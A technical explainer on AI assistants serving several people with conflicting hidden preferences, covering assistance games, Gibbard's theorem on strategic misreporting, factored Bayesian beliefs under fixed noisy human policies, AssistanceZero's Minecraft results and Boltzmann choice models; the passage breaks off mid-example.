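# Assisting several people at once: modelling them as noisy, non-strategic actors

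## Several people, one assistant: why this is a game

To act well on people's behalf, an AI assistant has to learn what they want, and much of its evidence is their behaviour, such as what they ask for, which options they pick and what they correct. A person who has the assistant to herself gains by making that evidence clear, but when people share an assistant and disagree about what it should do, each of them may gain by distorting the evidence. What one person should do then depends on what the others do and on how the assistant will interpret everyone's behaviour. Economists call such situations games, and they are hard to solve. A common workaround is to model each person as following a fixed rule with some randomness, and to have the assistant plan as if nobody were reacting to it.

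Most current systems do not model their users separately. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a scoping review, finds that many assistants built on large language models assume one user, down to the chat format, which has a single slot for human input. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. Even the strongest models often failed to keep a stable order of priority when users conflicted. The test fixes in advance what each user wants and whose wishes count for more, so it measures how well a model follows a stated rule. The theory below concerns the further problem of an assistant that must first find out what people want, when those people may have noticed that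 it is doing so.

### Planning with part of the state hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of one decision-maker that plans without seeing the true state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The decision-maker receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state. After each one, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which is the probability it gives each state of being the true one.

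*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small cooking example. A person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At each step, she and the assistant each prepare one portion of an ingredient or nothing, and the reward is 1 if they make the right meal. If she looks only at her recipe and at what is already on the counter, she is part of the environment for the assistant, like an oven with a hidden setting. The state is her recipe plus the ingredients prepared so far, and the observations are her actions.

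Suppose the assistant starts at 50% for each recipe, and that people who want a sandwich begin with bread 80% of the time, while people who want soup do so 20% of the time. When she takes bread, the assistant's belief in "sandwich" rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The assistant then compares plans by their average reward under that belief. A plan is an action now and a response to each thing she might do next. Preparing meat is a sensible start, since both recipes need exactly one portion and her next move will give more evidence about which one she wants.

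### One person, one shared reward

Now suppose she takes the assistant into account. She knows that tomatoes rule out a sandwich, so she reaches for them first to show the assistant that she wants soup. What her action means and how the assistant should respond now depend on each other. As Malik and colleagues point out, the assistant can no longer treat her as part of the environment, so the problem is no longer a POMDP.

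*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this situation its standard form, which later work usually calls an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in a shared world. The reward at each step is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and the parameter $\theta$ determines what the person wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. After that, both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. This shared reward makes it worthwhile for the person to teach and the assistant to learn, even though the rules require neither.

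In their example, a person makes two items by hand, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The assistant watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and before watching, the assistant considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she ignored the assistant she would make two staples. An assistant that expected this would infer that $\theta$ is below one half, act on the average of one quarter, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In the optimal solution, everyone with $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each.

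Finding such solutions looks hard, since each player's plan may depend on everything that has happened so far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrowed a method from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, studied teams of controllers who each have some private information and who all try to minimize a shared cost. They imagined a coordinator who sees only the information common to all the controllers. The coordinator gives each controller a prescription, which is a rule from private information to action, and the controller applies it. Choosing the prescriptions is a POMDP with one decision-maker. It can also require much less search. In their toy example with two controllers and binary variables, a direct search evaluates 256 pairs of strategies, while the coordinator's search evaluates 32.

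In an assistance game the person's only private information is $\theta$, so a prescription for her is a list with one action for each possible $\theta$: bread if she wants a sandwich, tomatoes if she wants soup. The coordinator picks this list and the assistant's action together, observes what she does, and uses the list to interpret her action and update the belief about $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this POMDP has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states (the number of world states times the number of possible reward parameters), and that it can match the reward of any pair of plans in the original game. Some optimal pair of plans therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$.

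The number of prescriptions still grows exponentially with the number of recipes. With four possible moves for each player, the coordinator in the kitchen has 4² × 4 = 64 options per step for two recipes and over four million for ten. Malik and colleagues avoid listing them all by computing the person's best reply to the assistant's plan during planning. Some shortcut of this kind is necessary at any realistic scale. *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, works in an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters.

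All this depends on the person using the rule that the coordinator gives her. In the one-person game she has good reason to, because the coordinator's total is her own reward, and a deviation that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. She may still fail to follow the rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their reduction assumes one can "effectively program both actors to follow a set coordination policy", and that nobody can do this with a human being. Two players who have to learn a good joint plan also face computational limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version and proves that, under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of plans would earn. These problems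 come from limited skill, communication and computing time, and the person never has a motive to evade the plan.

### Several people and a welfare function

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, replace the single person with $N$ people. Each person, or principal, has a private reward parameter $\theta_i$. A welfare function $W$ combines the individual rewards into a single objective for the assistant. $W$ could be the sum of the rewards, or the minimum, which depends only on whoever does worst. If one action gives two people 9 and 1 while another gives them 4 and 4, the sum favours the first action and the minimum the second. The model takes $W$ as given, so it does not settle which welfare function is morally right.

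Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write down the two aims separately. Let $\tau_i$ stand for what person $i$ does while the assistant is learning, $\tau_{-i}$ for what the others do, and $g$ for the procedure that turns all of this into the assistant's later behaviour $\tau$. Then

$$\text{assistant: } \max_{\tau} \; W\big(R_1(\tau), \dots, R_N(\tau)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{person } i\text{: } \max_{\tau_i} \; \mathbb{E}\, R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big).$$

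$W$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Any concern person $i$ has for the others is already included in $R_i$. If the $R_i$ differ, people's aims generally differ too.

Suppose two colleagues share the assistant in the office-supplies example. Ana, with $\theta = 0.7$, prefers paperclips, and Ben, with $\theta = 0.3$, prefers staples. For simplicity, each states a $\theta$ without giving anything up, and the assistant then makes the batch with the highest total stated value. If both are truthful, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to Ana and 50 to Ben. If Ana states 1 instead, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 63 to her and 27 to Ben, so she gains 13 and the true total drops from 100 to 90.

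We can still define a coordinator for this problem. It sees what everyone sees, hands each person a rule from $\theta_i$ to an action, and maximises $W$. Its task is a POMDP whose hidden state contains $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, and one solution is to tell Ana and Ben to state their true parameters, then make the best batch. The reduction fails when we return to the game, because Ana gets 50 if she states her true $\theta$ as instructed and 63 if she states 1, so she states 1. The coordinator's solution assumes that people follow instructions. Its value is therefore an upper bound on the welfare that the assistant can reach with people who pursue their own rewards, and the assistant may end up well below it.

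Ana's deviation also makes the assistant's belief inaccurate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that in an assistance game, how an observed action changes the assistant's belief depends on the person's entire policy, since only the policy fixes how likely that action was under each $\theta$. If only true paperclip enthusiasts state 1, the assistant can recognise them by it, but if everyone who leans towards paperclips states 1, it can't tell the enthusiasts from the rest. The assistant needs Ana's rule in order to interpret her, and her best rule depends on that interpretation and on Ben. In the one-person game, the coordinator could resolve this circularity by announcing a rule that the person was glad to use. With Ana and Ben, an announcement works only if each rule also serves the person who is to follow it, and the plan that maximises $W$ need not meet that condition.

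### Gibbard's theorem

A designer might therefore look for another procedure $g$, under which nobody needs to think about anybody else. Call a procedure straightforward if each person, whatever their preferences, has a course of action that is best for them no matter what the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if people may hold any preferences over the outcomes, a procedure without randomness can be straightforward only if one person can dictate the outcome or there are at most two possible outcomes. He later extended the result to procedures that involve chance, where the straightforward ones are random mixtures of two-outcome procedures and procedures that leave the choice to one person.

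The assistant in the office has three possible outcomes and no dictator, and, as the theorem implies, its procedure is not straightforward. Carla, with $\theta = 0.5$, likes the mixed batch best. If her colleague states 0, she gets it by stating 1, and if her colleague states 1, she gets it by stating 0. Her best statement therefore depends on her colleague's, and truthfully stating 0.5 doesn't get her the mixed batch in either case. Fickinger and colleagues extended the theorem to assistants that learn from people's demonstrations, provided that people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the assistant does afterwards.

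The theorem gives a reason to expect misreporting, because it shows that outside the two exceptions there are some preferences for which a person's best action depends on what others do. It does not establish how common those preferences are or how much a person gains by acting on them, so it can't predict how much misreporting there will be. The theorem also assumes that people can have any preferences, and Fickinger and colleagues discuss two well-known restrictions under which it no longer applies. One is to charge or pay people in money. The other applies when the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, which is true of the three batches. The assistant could ask Ana and Ben to name their favourite batch, add "mixed" as a third name, and make the middle one of the three. Neither could then gain by naming a false favourite. However,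 this procedure can reduce total welfare. If Ana's $\theta$ really were 1, it would make the mixed batch, worth 100 in total, when 90 paperclips would be worth 117. Fickinger and colleagues set both restrictions aside for demonstrations of real tasks, where rewards often have several peaks and no money changes hands.

The possible loss is clearer in a related problem, reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of outputs and a model learns from the comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. It also proves, using a close relative of Gibbard's theorem, that any method that removes the incentive to misreport can do $k$ times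 worse than the best possible policy when there are $k$ raters. Both results are worst cases. Under further assumptions, the paper shows that a method based on medians approximately removes the incentive to misreport and approaches the best policy as raters and data accumulate.

The common shortcut, which Fickinger and colleagues use for part of their analysis, is to assume that each person follows a fixed, noisy rule and ignores how the assistant will respond. The people then become part of the environment, as the cook was when she looked only at her recipe and the counter, and the assistant faces a POMDP. When is this assumption accurate enough, and what does it leave out?

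## How fixed human policies turn the game into a POMDP

A one-person version of this shortcut predates the term "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant that sees the world and everything she does but not her goal. The paper calls this a hidden-goal Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a POMDP in which the decision-maker sees the whole state.) The model includes the states, goals, rewards, both sides' actions and the person's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal. The policy need not be a good one. Because it is given, the assistant in effect faces one of several MDPs, one for each goal, and has to work out which one.

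Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this model treats the person as part of the environment and so leaves out her motive to teach. They add that many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, amount to tracking a belief under some fixed policy. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) stated the general result for one person, which is that finding the assistant's best reply to a fixed human policy in an assistance game is the same problem as solving a POMDP. *AssistanceZero*, which credits them with the result, calls this POMDP the assistance POMDP.

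### The problem for several people

Suppose $N$ people share the assistant. Person $i$ has the reward parameter $\theta_i$ and a fixed policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s, \theta_i)$, the probability that she takes action $a_i$ when the world is in state $s$. The hidden state of the assistance POMDP is the list $(s, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$. The assistant sees $s$, but it never sees the parameters, which stay constant. Its actions $a^R$ are the ones it had in the game. After each step it observes the new state $s'$ and what everybody did, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. If the people choose separately, the probability of this observation is

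$$P(s', a \mid s, \theta, a^R) = T(s' \mid s, a, a^R)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i \mid s, \theta_i),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the whole list of parameters and $T$ describes how the world responds to everyone's actions. Summing over all possible $a$ gives the transition probabilities of an ordinary POMDP. Malik and colleagues write the same equation for a single person.

Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking one shared meal with the assistant, and each wants either a sandwich or soup. Like the cook in the earlier example, each starts with bread 80% of the time when they want a sandwich and 20% of the time when they want soup. If Ana wants a sandwich and Ben wants soup, both take bread with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, exactly one does with probability 0.68, and neither does with probability 0.16. The assistant can use these probabilities to plan.

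The reward is $W$, applied to the rewards of the $N$ people and averaged over their possible actions. A POMDP adds up rewards step by step, so $W$ is applied at each step rather than to each person's total. The results are the same if $W$ is a sum, but they can differ if $W$ is a minimum. Suppose Ana gets 1 and Ben 0 today, and the reverse happens tomorrow. The daily minimums add up to 0, but each person's total is 1, so the minimum of the totals is 1. A designer who cares about totals has to include each person's running total in the state and apply $W$ at the end. The running totals make the state larger but introduce no new uncertainty, because each follows from $\theta_i$ and the public record.

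### How the belief changes

Suppose the assistant gives the combination $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$ the probability $b(\theta)$, and then sees $a$ and $s'$. Bayes' rule multiplies each combination's probability by the probability of what happened under that combination, and rescales:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a^R)\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s, \theta_i)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} b(\tilde\theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a^R)\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s, \tilde\theta_i)}.$$

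$T$ doesn't depend on the parameters, so it cancels. The assistant therefore learns what people want only from their actions, and the policies determine how much it learns. (The model of Fern and colleagues also allows the world's response to depend on the goal. In that case $T$ stays in the formula, and the new state is evidence too.)

Now suppose that before the step the belief is a product, $b(\theta) = \prod_i b_i(\theta_i)$, so that learning Ana's parameter would tell the assistant nothing about Ben's. The numerator then has one factor per person. The denominator adds up such products over all combinations, and a sum of this kind splits into one sum per person, just as $xu + xv + yu + yv = (x+y)(u+v)$. The result is

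$$b'(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{b_i(\theta_i)\,\pi_i(a_i \mid s, \theta_i)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta_i} b_i(\tilde\theta_i)\,\pi_i(a_i \mid s, \tilde\theta_i)},$$

which is again a product. If the initial belief is a product, the belief therefore remains one after every step, and the assistant can update each person's part separately.

The proof requires that people's parameters be independent of one another at the start, and that each person's action depend only on her own $\theta_i$, on public events (those the assistant also sees), and on chance that affects nobody else. The argument is the same if the whole public record replaces $s$.

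In the kitchen, the assistant starts with a 50% chance that each person wants a sandwich and a 50% chance that they want soup, independently of the other person. Ana takes bread and Ben doesn't. The four combinations of wishes now have probabilities 0.64 (Ana sandwich, Ben soup), 0.16 (both sandwich), 0.16 (both soup) and 0.04 (Ana soup, Ben sandwich). Updating the belief about each person separately gives the same result with less work, because the probabilities are 0.8 that Ana wants a sandwich and 0.8 that Ben wants soup, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the pair. With 10 people and 5 possible parameters each, the separate beliefs take 50 numbers, while a table of all combinations would take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The assistant's plan also needs only the visible state and these 50 numbers.

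*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, evolving preferences that people bring to assistants built on language models. Evolving preferences are the easier problem to handle. If each person's parameter changes by its own known rule, the assistant can apply that rule to its belief about her between steps, and the joint belief keeps its product form. Open-ended preferences are harder because the list of possible parameters may omit a person's true one, in which case the assistant will spread its belief over wrong options however it updates.

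### Sums, minimums and correlated wishes

The assistant can compute the expected sum of people's rewards from its separate beliefs about each person, even when its joint belief is not the product of those beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben each gain 1 from some option with probability one half, and 0 otherwise. The expected sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, however their tastes are related. The expected minimum is the probability that both gain, which does depend on how their tastes are related. It is 0.25 if their tastes are independent, 0.5 if they always agree, and 0 if they always disagree.

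The difference can change the decision. Suppose the alternative gives each of them 0.3 for certain. An assistant that maximises the sum prefers the uncertain option in all three cases (1 against 0.6). An assistant that maximises the minimum should take the safe option when tastes are independent (0.3 against 0.25) and the uncertain one when they always agree (0.5 against 0.3). With a product belief, the assistant can calculate the expected minimum from the separate beliefs, since the probability that everyone gains is the product of the individual probabilities. Otherwise, the separate beliefs don't determine it.

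Even when the objective is a sum over people, separate beliefs about each person are enough only to value the present step. If Ana and Ben tend to like the same things, Ana's next action is also evidence about what Ben likes, and a plan that leaves this out will undervalue watching her.

The problem of correlated tastes can be partly solved when the correlation comes from a common cause. Suppose that ten colleagues' wishes depend on which of three projects their team is working on, and are independent once the project is known. The assistant can keep a probability for each project and a product belief about the colleagues' wishes under each project, which takes 3 + 3 × 50 = 153 numbers.

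### Copying

The product form also fails when something the assistant cannot see links people's actions. Suppose Ana privately tells Ben what she wants, and he acts on her wish half the time and on his own the other half, always without error. Before they act, the assistant gives each of them an independent 50% chance of wanting a sandwich rather than soup. Ben then takes bread. The correct probabilities are now 50% that both want a sandwich, 25% that only Ana does, 25% that only Ben does, and 0 that both want soup, since he would not have taken bread in that case. Each of them now has a 75% chance of wanting a sandwich, so multiplying the separate beliefs would wrongly give about a 6% chance that both want soup.

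The error grows with the size of the group. Suppose ten people each want A or B, with every combination equally likely at first, and someone who wants A is three times as likely to act for A as someone who wants B. The first person acts for A, and the other nine copy her regardless of what they want. An assistant that treats the ten acts as independent multiplies 3 by itself ten times and concludes that "all ten want A" is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely as "all ten want B". The correct ratio is 3 to 1, because the other nine would have copied her in either case.

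This mistake makes the sum wrong even if the assistant keeps a separate belief about each person, because each belief is wrong. The assistant expects 7.5 people to want A, but the correct expectation is 5.25. It is also 92% sure that at least six want A, when the correct probability is 44%.

Copying does no such harm if the policies include it. Suppose the first act is for A, and each later person sees it, copies it with probability 0.8, and otherwise acts on her own wish. Someone who wants A then acts for A with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95, and someone who wants B does so with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Each later act for A has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, and the ten acts together give about 8 to 1. The belief is still a product, because each later person's action depends only on her own wish and the first act, which the assistant also saw.

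The dangerous links are therefore the ones the assistant can't see, such as a group chat or a shared template. A fact that the people know and the assistant doesn't can have the same effect. If Ana and Ben have both noticed that the tomatoes are mouldy, both will leave them alone, and the assistant may count this as two independent signs that they want a sandwich. Analyses of assistance games before 2024 mostly excluded such cases because, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes, they assumed that the person and the assistant both see the whole state of the world.

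### People who react to the assistant

People with fixed policies may still react to the assistant. Ana may leave the bread to the assistant once she has seen it start on the bread, or repeat a request that it ignored. Because the assistant's past actions are public, her policy can depend on them without breaking the product form. The state then has to include whatever part of the record the reactions depend on. Her policy counts as fixed as long as her rule for reacting is set before planning begins.

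In the equations of Malik and colleagues, the probability of the person's action under a fixed policy depends on the state, $\theta$ and the assistant's current action. In the game, it also depends on the assistant's plan, so the transition probabilities change with the plan and can't be written down in advance.

To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether Ana would act differently if the assistant had a different plan but the public record were the same. If she repeats her request because the assistant ignored it, she would repeat it under either plan. If she repeats it because she expects the assistant to weigh each wish by how often it hears it, she would stop once she learned that it counted each wish only once, so a fixed policy can't describe her.

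Fixed reactions also give the assistant a reason to experiment. It can put one tomato on the counter to see who objects, because its plan already accounts for a possible objection. But if the policies describe people as accepting whatever is already on the counter, an optimal plan may exploit that.

The rule may also describe a person who is still finding out what she wants. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study an assistant helping a person who chooses repeatedly among options without knowing their rewards and learns from what she receives. They warn that methods which assume near-optimal choices can fail for such a person. If her way of learning is fixed, the problem is still a POMDP, but its hidden state has to include what she has learned so far. *More Than Irrational* (2025) takes a similar approach to a person with limited memory, whom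 the assistant helps with reminders of things she has seen. The assistant must track what she currently remembers, which can grow with time, and standard planning algorithms often perform poorly on beliefs of that size.

### What "tractable" means

Fixing the human policies removes the need to search for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which each person's plan is a best reply to all the others. There is then one planner with one objective, so any POMDP algorithm applies. People call the shortcut tractable for this reason, but the remaining problem can still be hard.

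The clearest gain from fixing the human policies is that there are fewer options at each step. With $N$ people, the coordinator has $|A^R| \cdot \prod_i |A_i|^{|\Theta_i|}$ options, where the bars count the assistant's actions, person $i$'s actions and her possible parameters. For ten people with five parameters each, and four moves for everyone including the assistant, that is 4⁵¹, or about 5 × 10³⁰. In the assistance POMDP, the assistant has four options. Other quantities, such as the number of possible observations, still grow quickly with the number of people. Ten people with four moves each can produce 4¹⁰, about a million, different observations at every step, and an exact method has to plan for each one. Approximate methods usually sample a few instead.

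Fern and colleagues proved that even with one person to help, deciding whether the assistant has a plan whose expected reward over a limited number of steps reaches a given target is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm solves them. The proof translates a logic puzzle into the assistant's problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a statement of the form "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$ …" is true, where each variable is yes or no and a list of clauses must all hold once the variables are set.

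In the translation, the person secretly picks one clause as her goal and sets each "for every" variable by tossing a coin. The assistant sets each "there is" variable and earns 1 if the secret clause is true. It can be certain of earning 1 only if it can make every clause true whatever the coins show, which is possible exactly when the original statement is true. The only randomness in this construction is in the person's choices, and that is enough to make the problem as hard as a general POMDP. The problem with $N$ people is at least as hard, because it includes the case where all but one of them do nothing.

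Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. The person's coin tosses reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Real users usually reveal more, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, had already found a restricted problem with a strong guarantee. At each step, the assistant offers one piece of help, such as opening a door. The person accepts it if it suits her goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. Planning optimally is still PSPACE-complete, but a myopic rule does well. It drops every goal that contradicts what she has done, then offers the help most likely to suit her goal. Each refusal cuts the total probability of the remaining goals by at least half, so with 1,024 equally likely goals, she refuses at most ten offers.

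If ten people each had five equally likely goals and the assistant could help each of them separately, these limits would add up to about 23 refusals. But the guarantee assumes that an unhelpful offer carries no penalty. When people share one outcome and disagree about it, helping one person can harm another, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### A solved case with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero* shows how well approximate methods can work with one person. In a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, following a design that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate real players from recordings, and used it as the fixed human policy while they trained the assistant.

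They began with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant gave no help. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned from the rewards mainly to place none, and it ended up building little or nothing. Even the best of several variants built only 7% of the house.

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One neural network reads the record so far and has four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's next action, an estimate of the reward still to come, a prediction of the goal, and a prediction of the person's next action. To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible continuations. In each simulated step it

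- picks an action of its own, favouring those that look good or that it has tried less often;
- draws the person's action from the network's prediction;
- works out the resulting grid and averages the reward over the predicted goals.

The network's first output then learns to match the choices that the search settled on, and its second learns to match the rewards that followed. The goal and action predictions learn from the true design and the person's true actions, which are available because training takes place in simulation. In the assistance POMDP, the goal prediction serves as the belief, and the prediction of the person's next action is the fixed policy averaged over that belief.

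The goal prediction also uses a product form. It gives separate probabilities for the ten block types at each of the 1,100 positions, so 11,000 numbers replace a belief over more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Blocks in a house are far from independent, but the score is a sum over positions, so its expected value depends only on the separate probabilities. The network still learns from the connections between positions, because it predicts each block from the whole record.

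In 1,000 test sessions with houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27% of the house. The simulated person needed 158 placements and removals, compared with 200 when she built alone, and together they completed about 80% of the design, compared with 71%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what the search could add.

They then trained the assistant with a human model that combines planning with imitation, and tested it with real participants, who used significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. This is good evidence that an assistant can plan against a fixed policy and still help people who don't follow that policy exactly. But each participant wanted the same house that the assistant was trying to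 help build, so nobody had a reason to mislead it.

### Several people who disagree

As of October 2026, there appears to be no comparable result for several people with hidden and conflicting preferences, although in 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their game to groups with competing objectives. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for maximising the summed reward of several people who discount the future at different rates, but it assumes an MDP with known rewards. Yang and colleagues write down a weighted sum of the users' utilities but leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have an efficient learning method for hidden preferences, but only for a single person.

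In principle, AssistanceZero's algorithm extends to $N$ people. The network would predict a goal and a next action for each person, and the search would sample $N$ actions at each simulated step and apply $W$ to the predicted rewards. If $W$ is a sum, separate goal predictions would be enough, but if it is a minimum, the search would have to sample everyone's goals jointly. The harder part is obtaining $N$ policies that describe how people act when they disagree. Even for one person, Fern and colleagues name the lack of a policy for that person as one of the two main obstacles to intelligent assistance, along with computation. Their assistant learns the policy from experience, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational.

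## Noisy choice: what the Boltzmann model says about people

The usual way to make "close to rational" precise is the Boltzmann model. If $u(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to a person, the model gives her choice of $a$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta u(a')}}.$$

The rationality parameter β is zero or more. At β = 0 a person picks every action equally often, and when β is large she picks the best one almost every time. Only differences in value matter, because the odds of $a$ over $b$ are $e^{\beta(u(a)-u(b))}$. At β = 5, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick one option as another that is worth 0.2 less.

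The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a certain temperature has a certain energy. As a model of choice, it goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If so, each option has a fixed positive weight, and people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. Writing the weight of $a$ as $e^{\beta u(a)}$ gives the Boltzmann formula.

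Luce's condition tends to fail when some options are nearly the same. Suppose a woman likes pizza and noodles equally and has each half the time. If the pizzeria opens a second, identical branch, the model predicts that she will have noodles only a third of the time. She may well keep having noodles half the time and visit each branch a quarter of the time. An assistant that uses the model with β = 5 would then conclude that she values noodles 0.14 more than pizza. Assistants that choose among open-ended options, such as possible replies to a message, will meet many near-duplicates.

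### Which value goes into the exponent

The formula does not specify $u$, and work on assistants has used three different quantities. Fickinger and colleagues use the immediate reward of the action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does the same in its simplest case, but with the person's current estimate of that reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the more common definition, in which $u(a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. When an assistant is present, this total is usually calculated as if the assistant did nothing. Malik and colleagues instead use the total reward she can expect given how the assistant plans to respond to each of her actions.

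These choices can lead to very different predictions. In the kitchen, a person who wants tomato soup gets a reward only when the soup is ready, so every first move has an immediate reward of 0. A model based on immediate reward therefore predicts that she will take bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing with probability 25% each. A model based on the value of acting alone gives bread, meat and tomatoes equal probability, since she needs all three, and gives doing nothing a lower probability if she is in any hurry. If she wanted a sandwich, the same model would predict that she is very unlikely to take tomatoes, because they would spoil it.

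If she takes the assistant's plan into account, starting with tomatoes becomes her best choice when she wants soup, because it shows the assistant what she wants. Her choice probabilities then depend on the plan, so she is strategic. Models based on immediate reward or on the value of acting alone are non-strategic, and a designer can write down their probabilities before the assistant has any plan. Only these two models give a fixed human policy, and planning with the strategic model takes special methods.

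### Noise and strategy are separate

People can make mistakes without being strategic, and they can be strategic while making mistakes. The four combinations correspond to four standard models:

| | Ignores how others will respond | Takes their responses into account |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | Each person takes the action that is best for her on its own | Nash equilibrium: each person's plan is a best reply to everyone else's |
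| **Noisy** | Boltzmann model with immediate reward or the value of acting alone | Quantal response equilibrium |

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In this equilibrium, people choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one, and each person values her actions using correct beliefs about how likely the others are to take each of theirs. In the most common form, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula. Each person's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so all the probabilities must be consistent with one another.

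Suppose that Ana and Ben, who share the office assistant, each either state the truth (0.7 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben) or exaggerate (1 for Ana, 0 for Ben). If both tell the truth or both exaggerate, they get the mixed batch, worth 50 to each. If only one exaggerates, that person gets 63 and the other gets 27. Exaggerating gains a person 13 if the other is truthful and 23 if not, so in the Nash equilibrium both always exaggerate.

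Now suppose they make mistakes, with β = 0.1. If Ben exaggerates 90% of the time, Ana gains 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 23 = 22 on average by exaggerating, and the formula gives her a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or 90%, of doing so. The same holds for Ben, so it is a quantal response equilibrium for both to exaggerate 90% of the time. The noise makes them truthful 10% of the time, but they still have an incentive to exaggerate.

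A non-strategic model would predict that each person tells the truth half the time, because a statement has no value of its own. Designers who want to learn from statements or ratings therefore usually treat them as choices of the outcome itself, which assumes that people are sincere.

### What the noise reveals

When an assistant serves several people, the noise in their choices is surprisingly useful because it shows how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Suppose Dana and Eli share an assistant that books one lunch a day for both of them. The options are noodles, pizza and tacos, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Dana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Eli. Pizza has the highest sum, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, although neither ranks it first. For some weeks they take turns choosing, each according to their own immediate reward, and then the assistant takes over.

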